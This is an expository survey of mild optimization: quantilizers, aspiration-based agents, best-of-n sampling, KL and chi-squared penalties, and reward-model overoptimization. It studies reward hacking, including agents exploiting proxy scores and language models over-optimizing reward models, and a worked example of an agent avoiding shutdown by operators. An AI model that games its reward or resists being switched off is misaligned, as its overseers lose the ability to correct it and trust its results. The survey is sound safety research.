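| Environment | Demonstrations | Score given to the agent | True score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Loses a point for every step before the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line |
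| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time spent upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's own score | The game's score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

Carey treated a whole episode of play as one action, which avoids the compounding that occurs when an agent quantilizes each step. He ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction $q$. The imitation baseline was the same kind of network trained on all the demonstrations. The maximizers were reinforcement learning agents that used a different standard algorithm in each game.

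Carey points out that this procedure differs from an exact quantilizer because it uses a sample of demonstrations rather than the base distribution, and because the network copies the selected demonstrations imperfectly. The top 1% contains only about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, so a network trained on them may have learned to play badly even if the selection rule is good.

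Carey is inconsistent about which values of $q$ he tested. His description of the methods gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption to the results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. The caption is probably correct, because his discussion refers to a result at 0.01.

### What the quantilizers achieved

In all three games, the maximizers earned high proxy scores but low true scores, and the quantilizers earned higher true scores than the maximizers. Theory did not guarantee this result for Mountain Car or Hopper, where Carey set no upper or lower limit on the implicit reward.

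The quantilizers did less well against imitation than against the maximizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat imitation, but those with a higher $q$ hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey nevertheless writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". The quantilizers did outperform the maximizers, but imitation was also a baseline, and a quantilizer clearly beat it only in Hopper.

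Quantilization had the strongest theoretical support in Video Pinball, where the implicit reward is a penalty for trapping the ball and can never be positive, so Taylor's guarantee applies. Yet lowering $q$ had no clear effect even on the proxy score, which suggests that the networks did not learn to reproduce the better games that Carey had selected for them. The result shows how far a trained system can fall short of an exact quantilizer. It doesn't count against the theorem, which concerns exact quantilizers and sets a lower bound on their performance but doesn't guarantee that they will beat imitation.

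Quantilization succeeded in Hopper because human demonstrations with more forward lean also tended to have higher true scores, so selecting by the proxy selected better examples. Leaning too far makes the robot fall, but people who were trying to hop forward rarely raised their proxy score that way. The demonstrations probably also left a lot of room for improvement. Carey and a student volunteer recorded them in about four hours, at a few seconds per attempt, so many attempts must have ended quickly. In a game that people already play well, the best 1% of demonstrations may be little better than the average.

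The Hopper agent, the clearest success of a quantilizer over imitation, also departed from quantilization. Its networks predicted whether a person would push each joint forward, push it back or leave it alone, and the agent averaged the predicted movements instead of picking one at random. If half of the selected demonstrations pushed a joint forward and half pushed it back, the agent would leave it still, which none of the demonstrators did. Taylor's bound depends on the random choice, so it does not cover this agent, which can take actions that have zero probability under the base distribution.

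Carey compared quantilizers only with pure imitation and pure maximizing. He did not test the approach he criticizes most in his theory, maximizing the score minus a penalty for unusual actions, so the experiments don't show whether a quantilizer does better than such an agent in practice. They also couldn't measure how often a quantilizer causes a rare disaster. In these games the maximizer's exploit was easy to find and the only harm was lost points, and five training runs per setting would almost never reveal a harm that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

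## New designs for agents that do not maximize, 2022–2026

Carey could compare different values of $q$ because he had written the true score for each game himself. Designers who lack a true score need another way to choose $q$. In January 2023 Jeremy Gillen, then in a training programme for new alignment researchers, proposed calculating it from tests of the proxy's accuracy, so that an agent with a less reliable proxy optimizes less. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues went further in 2023 and 2024, working on agents that have no quantity to maximize.

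### Setting q from the accuracy of the proxy

Gillen's proxy is a learned model that predicts how good a policy is on a scale from 0 to 1. For each policy $\pi$ it gives a probability density $\phi$ over possible values, so it can be confident about some policies and unsure about others. The designers also have a base distribution $\gamma$ over policies, such as a model of human behaviour. The method has four steps:

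1. The designers test the proxy on policies from $\gamma$ that they kept out of its training and whose true value $V(\pi)$ they know. The error on each is $-\log \phi(V(\pi) \mid \pi)$, which is low if the proxy gave the true value a high density. Standard statistics then give an upper limit $B$ on the average error across $\gamma$.
2. The agent's distribution $p$ multiplies the base probability of each policy by a weight and rescales the results. Gillen defines $q$ as the average weight under $\gamma$ divided by the highest weight. For a quantilizer, the weights are 1 in the top fraction and 0 elsewhere, so this is the usual $q$. No density ratio can exceed $1/q$, and Taylor's bound therefore applies.
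3. The proxy's error takes the place of the hidden cost. It can be negative, so Gillen adds a constant $C$ that keeps the sum from falling below zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[-\log \phi(V(\pi) \mid \pi)\right] + C \;\le\; \frac{B + C}{q}$$

4. The agent considers every utility function that satisfies this limit and uses the distribution $p$ with the best worst case.

As with hidden cost, a lower $q$ raises the score but loosens the limit in step 3.

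The trade-off is easier to see with a simpler measure of accuracy, the average distance between the proxy score and the true value. If the designers know only that this average is at most $k$ under the base distribution, the best choice is always a quantilizer. Taylor proved this in 2015, and Gillen came across her proof only days before publishing. Suppose proxy scores under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction $q$ then has an average score of $1 - q/2$, and the guaranteed value is $1 - q/2 - k/q$, which is highest at $q = \sqrt{2k}$.

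| Highest possible average error $k$ | Best $q$ | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Halving $q$ requires a proxy that is four times as accurate, and the designers have to demonstrate that accuracy. To be 95% confident that a proxy is as accurate as the last row requires, they would need to test it on about 15,000 policies, even if it made no errors. For a $q$ of one in a million, they would need about six trillion. Gillen's method therefore does not make hard tasks easier, but designers can use it to calculate how much testing a given $q$ requires.

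Designers could use a theoretical bound in place of test data, but such bounds are loose. Gillen cites one for a program that recognizes handwritten digits. The bound guarantees an error rate of at most about 16%, while the estimated true rate is 1.8%. In the example above, a bound nine times too high would make $q$ three times too high and the agent milder than it needs to be.

With the full method's logarithmic error, the best distribution is not always a quantilizer. In some of Gillen's simulations, it excluded the highest-scoring policies as well as the low-scoring ones, because the proxy's estimates for the highest-scoring policies were too noisy. Commenters had earlier suggested trimming the top by a fixed rule, whereas here the cutoff depends on the proxy's uncertainty.

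Gillen expected this uncertainty to be much easier to learn than human values. The rule could be as simple as making the agent less certain about situations the less they resemble the training data. Designers could then describe a single task, such as running an experiment, and leave the value of everything else uncertain. He wanted such an agent to assist with alignment research.

### Objections to Gillen's method

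One commenter pointed out that almost any way of restraining an agent is optimal against some worst case. One example is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another on average. The commenter thought the useful question was which worst case designers want to guard against. Gillen agreed, and replied that his worst case was the right one because it concerns the errors that selection favours, and because designers can measure the limit instead of guessing it.

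Another commenter expected people to let the agent optimize slightly more than the calculation allows. Each small increase would bring some benefit and little harm, until one crossed a threshold. Gillen accepted the point but hoped that people would be less tempted to adjust a calculated $q$ than one chosen by hand.

Long plans pose another difficulty. Like the commenter on infrafunctions, Gillen wanted the agent to draw each piece of a plan conditional on the earlier ones, but one of his readers doubted that a real system would have the exact conditional probabilities this requires. The doubt is serious because small errors multiply. If the agent gave its chosen piece 10% too much probability at each of 50 steps, the plan's density ratio would be about 117 times too high.

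Gillen acknowledged that his agent might build a maximizer. His best idea for preventing this was to penalize policies that gain much more power than he would expect a quantilizer to gain. Such a penalty is an impact measure, although in the same discussion he said that impact measures remedy one symptom of a flawed utility function.

### A target range instead of a maximum

Heitzig assumed that nobody can specify human welfare well enough for a machine. He reasoned that a powerful agent optimizing a slightly wrong objective can do enormous harm, so no powerful agent should optimize any objective. He considered avoiding optimization necessary but not sufficient for safety, and also wanted to prevent any agent, human or artificial, from acquiring too much power. By his standard, a quantilizer is an optimizer because it maximizes an adjusted version of its reward.

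In an aspiration-based design, the user gives the agent a range for the expected total of some measurable quantity, and the agent looks for a policy whose expected total falls within it. The quantity doesn't have to measure welfare. Unlike a satisficer's threshold, the range has an upper end, so the agent also rejects policies whose expected total is too high.

The upper end of the range also removes the incentive, seen in the pink car example, to make success ever more certain. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the expected total is the probability of success. Heitzig requires the user to ask for a probability well below 100%, for example between 94% and 96%. A plan with a 99.99% chance of success is outside that range, so the agent has no reason to look for it. However, the agent may have to fail on purpose. If every simple plan works 99.9% of the time, it has to do nothing about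 one time in twenty.

### Passing the range from one step to the next

Suppose that a robot has two days to make paperclips and that the user wants an expected total between 9 and 11. The numbers here are invented. On the first day the robot can choose between three methods:

| Method | Made on day 1 | Possible expected total after day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | 4 | 4 to 12 |
| A small machine | 8 | 8 to 28 |
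| A factory | 50 | 50 to 500 |

The factory cannot give a total near 10, but the other two methods can. Their totals suit the user equally well, so a safety criterion can decide between them. A criterion that favours small changes to the surroundings, or penalises giving the robot abilities it doesn't need, would select the hand tools.

After the first day, the robot needs 5 to 7 more paperclips on average. There is a one-half chance that a delivery of wire will arrive. The robot can make up to 12 paperclips if the wire arrives and up to 4 if it doesn't, so it can't aim for 5 to 7 in both cases.

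The robot instead keeps the target at the same relative position within whatever is possible. Before the delivery, the expected number it could still make ranges from $m = 0$ to $M = 8$. Once it knows about the delivery, the range is from $m'$ to $M'$, and each end $e$ of the target becomes

$$e' = m' + \frac{e - m}{M - m}\,(M' - m')$$

The original target runs from 62.5% to 87.5% of the way up the range. The new target is therefore 7.5 to 10.5 paperclips with the wire and 2.5 to 3.5 without it. The lower ends average 5 and the upper ends average 7, so the robot meets the original target in expectation.

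If the wire arrives, the robot might be able to make 8 paperclips with the tools on its bench, or 10 if it also borrows the neighbour's pliers. Both numbers are within the target, and the safety criterion favours using only the bench tools. If the robot could make only 6 or 12, it could choose between them with equal probability, for an average of 9.

That last option shows a weakness of targets for an expected total. A 2% chance of 500 paperclips, and otherwise none, also has an expected total of 10. Designers would need another criterion against such gambles. Safety criteria, like impact measures, can have flaws, and an agent that always took the action with the best safety score would exploit them. Heitzig's first rule, never to optimize for any metric, forbids this too, so the agent would have to choose more loosely, for example at random with more weight on safer actions.

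To find the highest possible total for the top of the range, a system has to work out what a maximizer would do, even if it never acts that way. The designers can avoid this by taking the ends of the range from two ordinary policies, one that makes few paperclips and one that makes many, since the rescaling works for those too.

Several readers questioned whether an agent without an objective makes sense. One argued that any agent whose choices are consistent enough that others can't exploit it behaves as if it maximized some utility function. Heitzig replied that this is true of any program, because one can always define a function that equals 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for everything else. Such a function is fitted to the behaviour afterwards and doesn't show that the program searched for a maximum, and he regarded that search as the dangerous part.

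Another reader thought the danger came from capable agents with the wrong goals, whether or not they maximize, because power helps with almost any goal. Heitzig agreed that power would often be useful, but said he had not yet seen a formal argument that non-maximizing agents would seek it as often as maximizers would.

### Do milder agents seek less power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* had already given a relevant formal result. It compares how an agent behaves under a utility function and under every relabelling of it, where a relabelling assigns the same numbers to the outcomes in a different order. If a larger set of outcomes contains $n$ copies of a smaller one, at least $n$ times as many relabellings lead the agent to favour the larger set as lead it to favour the smaller. Seeking power means keeping many outcomes within reach, so it usually leads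 to the larger set.

The paper's example simplifies the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes. The player either dies at once to a ghost or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order gives six utility functions. The table shows the player's chance of survival, and its row for a target range is not part of the paper's example.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
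|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Target range from 4 to 6 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Random choice | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The satisficer here chooses at random among the outcomes that meet its threshold. One third of the utility functions make it strictly more likely to survive than to die, not two thirds as the paper's caption states. The rest make survival and death equally likely. The theorem still holds because no utility function makes death more likely.

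Quantilizers with a uniform base distribution behave the same way. With $q = 1/3$ the quantilizer is the maximizer in the table, with $q = 2/3$ it matches the satisficer, and with $q = 1$ it chooses at random. The average is 67% in each case because two of the three outcomes involve survival and these rules distinguish death from a cherry only by its utility. A more general theorem in the paper covers every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. Neither mildness alone nor a target range therefore removes the tendency.

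The theorem may not apply to an agent whose decision rule uses other information. Suppose that the ghost represents operators who switch the agent off, and that a base distribution of human behaviour assigns 80% probability to this outcome and 10% to each of the other two. A 0.5-quantilizer then stays on with a probability of 0%, 20% or 40%, depending on whether it ranks being switched off first, second or third. Under all six utility functions, it is more likely to accept being switched off than to stay on. At $q = 0.1$, however, it stays on in four of the six cases, the same four as the maximizer. The paper's conjecture about non-uniform base distributions excludes this example.

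Aspiration-based agents can escape this in a similar way through their safety criteria, which may penalize an action for keeping the agent switched on, regardless of the action's utility. The design then has to rely on these criteria to discourage staying on, because the target range cannot.

The theorem counts relabellings of outcomes, but designers do not choose utility functions by relabelling outcomes. How often real agents would seek power depends on which objectives people give them and what training produces. The paper acknowledges that its results do not prove that anyone will build a power-seeking agent. The results do answer part of Heitzig's question by showing that the tendency to seek power does not depend on maximizing.

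### Language models on tasks that call for balance

An objective can itself make excess undesirable, as body temperature does for an animal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models would keep to such objectives over many steps. They used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each ten times on four tasks, with 100 steps per run:

- Sustainability: harvest food from a supply that regrows more slowly if the model takes too much.
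- One target: keep a single quantity near a set level while it drifts at random.
- Two targets: do the same for two independent quantities.
- Diminishing returns: divide a limited harvest between two goods, each of which adds less reward the more of it the model already has.

At every step the model received the current numbers and the reward for its last action. The reward fell when a quantity went too far above its target.

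Both models mostly succeeded with one target. On sustainability, one harvested too little and the other too much, though it never used up the supply. The worst failures came on the two tasks with two objectives, often after a period of good play. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give these examples:

| Task | Model | Start of the failure | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 31 | One quantity 10,978 above its target |
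| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | One quantity 227 above its target |
| Two targets | GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | One quantity 131 above its target |
| Diminishing returns | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | 1,076 of one good and 154 of the other |
| Diminishing returns, with a hint to balance | GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | 125 of one good and 1,105 of the other |

The hint improved results considerably but did not prevent every failure. The models went wrong long before the record of earlier steps filled their memory, and they rarely recovered. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum version of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta point to a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine. Those runs also went off course at points with no clear relation to when the model's memory filled up.

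Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to a runaway optimizer and suggest that models may fall back on maximizing a single objective. But a model maximizing the reward in these tasks would have kept both quantities on target and divided its harvest evenly, and the models could see the reward they were losing. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini increased the amount it added from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, almost always in steps of five, which looks more like continuing a number sequence than pursuing a goal. In the same run, it kept the other quantity within about ten units of its target at every step shown.

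This fits another of their hypotheses, "self-imitation drift", in which a model increasingly copies its own recent actions and loses track of its instructions. A third hypothesis is that training simply adds up the different objectives. Ten units of one good and none of another then count as much as five of each, so a model would have no reason to learn to balance them. The experiments do not separate these explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ask whether the failures reflect limited ability, biases from training or some deeper default.

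The paper also does not give failure rates or total scores. Its examples are a selection, and some runs stayed on course to the end. Both models were also far weaker than the best systems of 2026. The tests are still relevant to mild optimization because the reward correctly specified how much was enough, and the models went past that amount anyway. Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents follow their rules by definition, whereas a trained model may not follow the rule its designers intended.

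## Quantilizer-like methods in language models, 2022–2026

Even if a trained model doesn't follow a mild rule by itself, designers can apply one to its outputs. This is much easier with language models than it looked in 2016, when Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty with quantilizers was finding a base distribution. A language model pretrained to predict human-written text assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and its owner can sample as many answers as the computing budget allows. For many everyday tasks, a few samples are enough to find a good answer, so $q$ does not have to be tiny.

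Developers commonly improve on this distribution by drawing several answers and keeping the best, or by training the model to score higher while penalizing it for drifting from its starting point. Taylor's bound on hidden cost holds for the first method but not, in general, for the second.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores each answer, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The reward model is usually a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls this the most widely used way to align a model's outputs without retraining it. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes it as a strong baseline even when $n$ is small.

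Suppose the model gives answer $a$ a probability of $D(a)$. The system can return $a$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws is $a$, so the probability $S(a)$ that it does so satisfies

$$S(a) \;\le\; 1-(1-D(a))^n \;\le\; n\,D(a)$$

The density ratio is therefore at most $n$, the same bound as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. Best-of-n is the smallest case of building a quantilizer by sampling, since it keeps only one draw.

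The proof does not use the scores, so the bound holds even if the reward model is wrong about every answer. It also holds for the variant in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which picks one of the $n$ draws at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. At $\lambda = 0$ the variant samples from the base distribution, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

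Best-of-n and the matching quantilizer still distribute probability differently. An answer's rank $u$ is the share of the base distribution that scores below it, ignoring ties. Best-of-n has density $n u^{n-1}$ at rank $u$, which reaches $n$ only at the top. The quantilizer has density $1/q$ across the top fraction $q$ and zero everywhere else.

| | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density ratio | 100 | 100 |
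| Average rank | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Chance that the answer is in the top 1% | 63% | 100% |
| KL divergence from the base distribution | 3.6 nats | 4.6 nats |

The last row is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's own choices:

$$KL(S\,\|\,D) = \sum_a S(a)\,\log\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}$$

The KL divergence from the base distribution, in nats, is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for best-of-n and $\log(1/q)$ for a quantilizer. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that the true figure for best-of-n is somewhat lower because the set of possible texts is discrete.

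The quantilizer achieves a higher rank than best-of-n for the same limit on hidden cost, as Taylor's optimality theorem requires. In the worked example from 2015, where the disastrous action has a base probability of one in a million, best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantilizer both cause a disaster about once in 10,000 choices. But best-of-100 has an average score of 8.2, compared with the quantilizer's 10.0, because more than a third of the time none of its 100 draws is in the top 1%. Subtracting the hidden cost leaves 7.2 and 9.0. However, best-of-100 is very simple to run, while the exact quantilizer would require ranking every possible text, which nobody can do.

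The bound applies to one selection among complete answers. If a system instead picks the best draft of each paragraph in turn, the density ratios multiply, as they do when a quantilizer acts step by step.

### How true quality changes as n grows

The bound limits rare harm but does not show whether selection makes a typical answer better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model. The answers came from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human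 demonstrations.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's average gold score set to zero, the curve for best-of-n was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats, and it predicted the results well.

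The formula implies that the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that $d$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so the decline is slow. If the peak were at $n = 30$, best-of-n would still be better than a single draw until $n$ reached about 46,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peak gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection because it started out better, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

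Gao and colleagues include the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" among their sample questions. At $n = 10$ the selected answer was "A sponge". At $n = 100$ it was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$ it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions do not follow the average trend. The example also shows that the gold model's scores can be wrong, and they acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between labels and what people want.

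Later work has tried to find the best $n$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point where true reward starts to fall. Its main theorem states that true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ increases. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this turning point from examples with both a proxy score and a true score. Gillen's method for setting $q$ similarly requires policies whose true value the designers know.

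The theorem as printed covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 70th percentiles of proxy score, 1 for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is 0.21 for a single draw, 0.26 at $n = 2$, 0.12 at $n = 10$ and 0.63 at $n = 100$, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if the true reward, plotted against proxy rank, changes direction at most once. That shape is plausible, but designers would have to check for it, because without it a system that has safely passed one peak might have another ahead. Khalaf and colleagues also describe reward hacking as inevitable, although their theorem allows true reward to keep improving indefinitely.

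Reward hacking in best-of-n was still an open problem in 2026. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several reward models reduces it but does not eliminate it, and proposes a pessimistic scoring method that leaves the reward model unchanged. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the result depends on the amount of preference data, which is the quantity designers can most easily increase. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the choice of $n$ as a trade-off between reward and computation, since each extra draw takes as much computation as the last but adds less reward.

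### Training with a KL penalty

A developer who trains the model to score higher needs only one draw per answer afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model supplies the reward, and the developer usually subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model $D$:

$$\max_S\; \mathbb{E}_S[r] - \beta\, KL(S\,\|\,D)$$

With exact optimization, the best $S$ multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. This is the "Boltzmann optimizer" of the railway junction example, with $1/\beta$ as the optimizing power. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that every cutting-edge language model of the time was a reinforcement learning agent with a penalty of this kind.

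A small KL divergence does not limit expected hidden cost the way a bound on the density ratio does. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so an agent can have an enormous ratio on a few answers if it rarely chooses them. Suppose an answer has a base probability of one in a trillion, and the agent gives it 1% while otherwise behaving like the base distribution. The density ratio is ten billion, but the KL divergence is only 0.22 nats. If the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of 0.01, all of it from that answer, the agent's expected hidden cost is 100 million. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a $q$ of about 0.8 and an expected hidden cost of at most 0.0125.

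With a still rarer answer, the agent's expected hidden cost would be even higher at the same KL divergence, and there is no limit to this. KL divergence does limit the probability of a disaster, but only loosely. If the base distribution causes one with probability $d$, the highest probability $p$ that an agent can reach satisfies

$$p\log\frac{p}{d} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-d} = KL$$

If $d$ is one in a million and the KL divergence is 3.6 nats, $p$ is about 31%. Best-of-100 has the same KL divergence, but its $p$ cannot exceed one in 10,000.

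A penalized agent reaches these worst cases only if the reward model gives the harmful answers very high scores. If no answer can score more than $h$ above the base average, the optimal agent's density ratio is at most $e^{h/\beta}$. This cap is about 22,000 when $h = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and it grows very fast as the designers weaken the penalty.

The two methods are nearly equivalent when the score is an answer's rank. Khalaf and colleagues propose "Best-of-Poisson" sampling, which draws one answer plus a random number of others, averaging $\mu$, and keeps the best. At the same average score, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the penalized optimum's. The density they give implies a maximum density ratio of $\mu + 1$, which is the average number of draws. A designer can therefore get almost the same trade-off as KL-penalized training and keep Taylor's bound, as long as the scores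 are bounded and there is enough compute for the draws.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. In their reinforcement learning runs, it raised the proxy score for a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so they advised against using KL divergence to compare methods.

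Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred these models' answers.

### Errors with heavy tails

Whether the worst case matters in practice depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) write the proxy score as true utility plus an error, and distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, so very large errors are less rare than under a light-tailed one.

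Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. The policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time but occasionally produces an answer with an extremely high score. Suppose that a base model's answers exceed a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so that one in a trillion scores above 10,000. If a new policy raises that probability to one in 1,000, the average score rises by more than 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.02. If it instead produces answers scoring above one million with a probability of one in 100,000, the average again rises by more than 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. When the true utility has light tails, these policies are no more useful on average than the base model, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

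A quantilizer could follow the first of these policies only if its $q$ were one in a billion or lower. But Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that samples from the base distribution conditional on the score exceeding a threshold, which is essentially a quantilizer. If the errors are independent of true utility and have much heavier tails, the agent's average utility returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because nearly all of the highest scores come from large errors. Taylor's bound still holds at every $q$, but lowering $q$ eventually gives no improvement over the base model's average. They also prove that average utility rises without limit if the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed and true utility has no upper limit.

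Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, both on random strings and on text from a chat model. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

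The finding doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, because light tails should have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in real reward models depend on true utility, and they give an example where this limits what optimization can achieve. True utility follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy has no error for answers with a utility below −1 or above 1, and a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. A proxy score of 10 could come from an answer that is ten standard deviations better than average, or from one with a utility of at most 1 and an error of about 4.5 standard deviations. The second is far more likely, so average utility approaches 1 as scores rise instead of growing without limit, even though the proxy is unbiased at every level of utility. The limit is 1, rather than the zero that Kwa and colleagues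 give, because among the answers with errors, those with a utility just below 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score.

### Penalizing large density ratios

If the fault of KL divergence is that it hardly notices a very large density ratio on a few answers, designers could use a penalty that does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

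$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{S(a)}{D(a)} - 1\right]$$

An exact quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of $1/q - 1$ from its base distribution, and any cap on the density ratio also caps this divergence. Maximizing expected score while limiting the divergence gives an agent that multiplies each action's base probability by an amount proportional to how far the action's score lies above a threshold. This is the best response at $r = 2$ in the theory of infrafunctions.

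Laidlaw and colleagues start from what designers can reasonably expect of a proxy. They require only that it correlate with the true reward under the base policy, with some correlation $r > 0$, and define reward hacking as doing worse than the base policy by the true reward. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

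When a quantilizer's proxy scores are normally distributed, the theorem gives the correlation at which the designers are guaranteed to do no worse than the base distribution.

| $q$ | Proxy gain, in standard deviations | Correlation required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 0.994 |

The condition is demanding, and a correlation measured from samples can be misleading. In the 2015 worked example, the proxy and the true value agree perfectly except on a one-in-a-million disaster. Designers who compared them on 10,000 samples would have a 99% chance of missing the disaster and measuring a correlation of exactly 1. The real correlation is 0.11, which is too low for the theorem to guarantee anything for a 0.01-quantilizer. Taylor's bound still guarantees a net value of 9 because it uses the average hidden cost, which is small,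 while the correlation depends on the square of the cost.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how much time two policies spend in each state, as Kosoy's quantilal control does. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, an agent with an incentive to save money gives slightly less insulin each time. Its individual actions look almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the time spent in each state catches this problem, which penalizing differences in action probabilities misses.

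They tested both kinds of penalty in four realistic settings and a gridworld. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For RLHF the two ways of measuring departure are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence differs.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, action probabilities | Chi-squared, time in states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
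| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy. The penalty on time spent in states made the largest difference, especially in the glucose simulation, where the usual penalty on action probabilities gave no improvement. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was less consistent. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on time spent in states gave the best result. In RLHF, the gap of 0.13 between chi-squared and KL was smaller than the spread between runs of the KL agent.

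Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which real designers cannot do, so the table shows what each method can achieve when well tuned. Their wider tests suggest that chi-squared works over a larger range of strengths, which would matter more to a designer who has to guess the strength.

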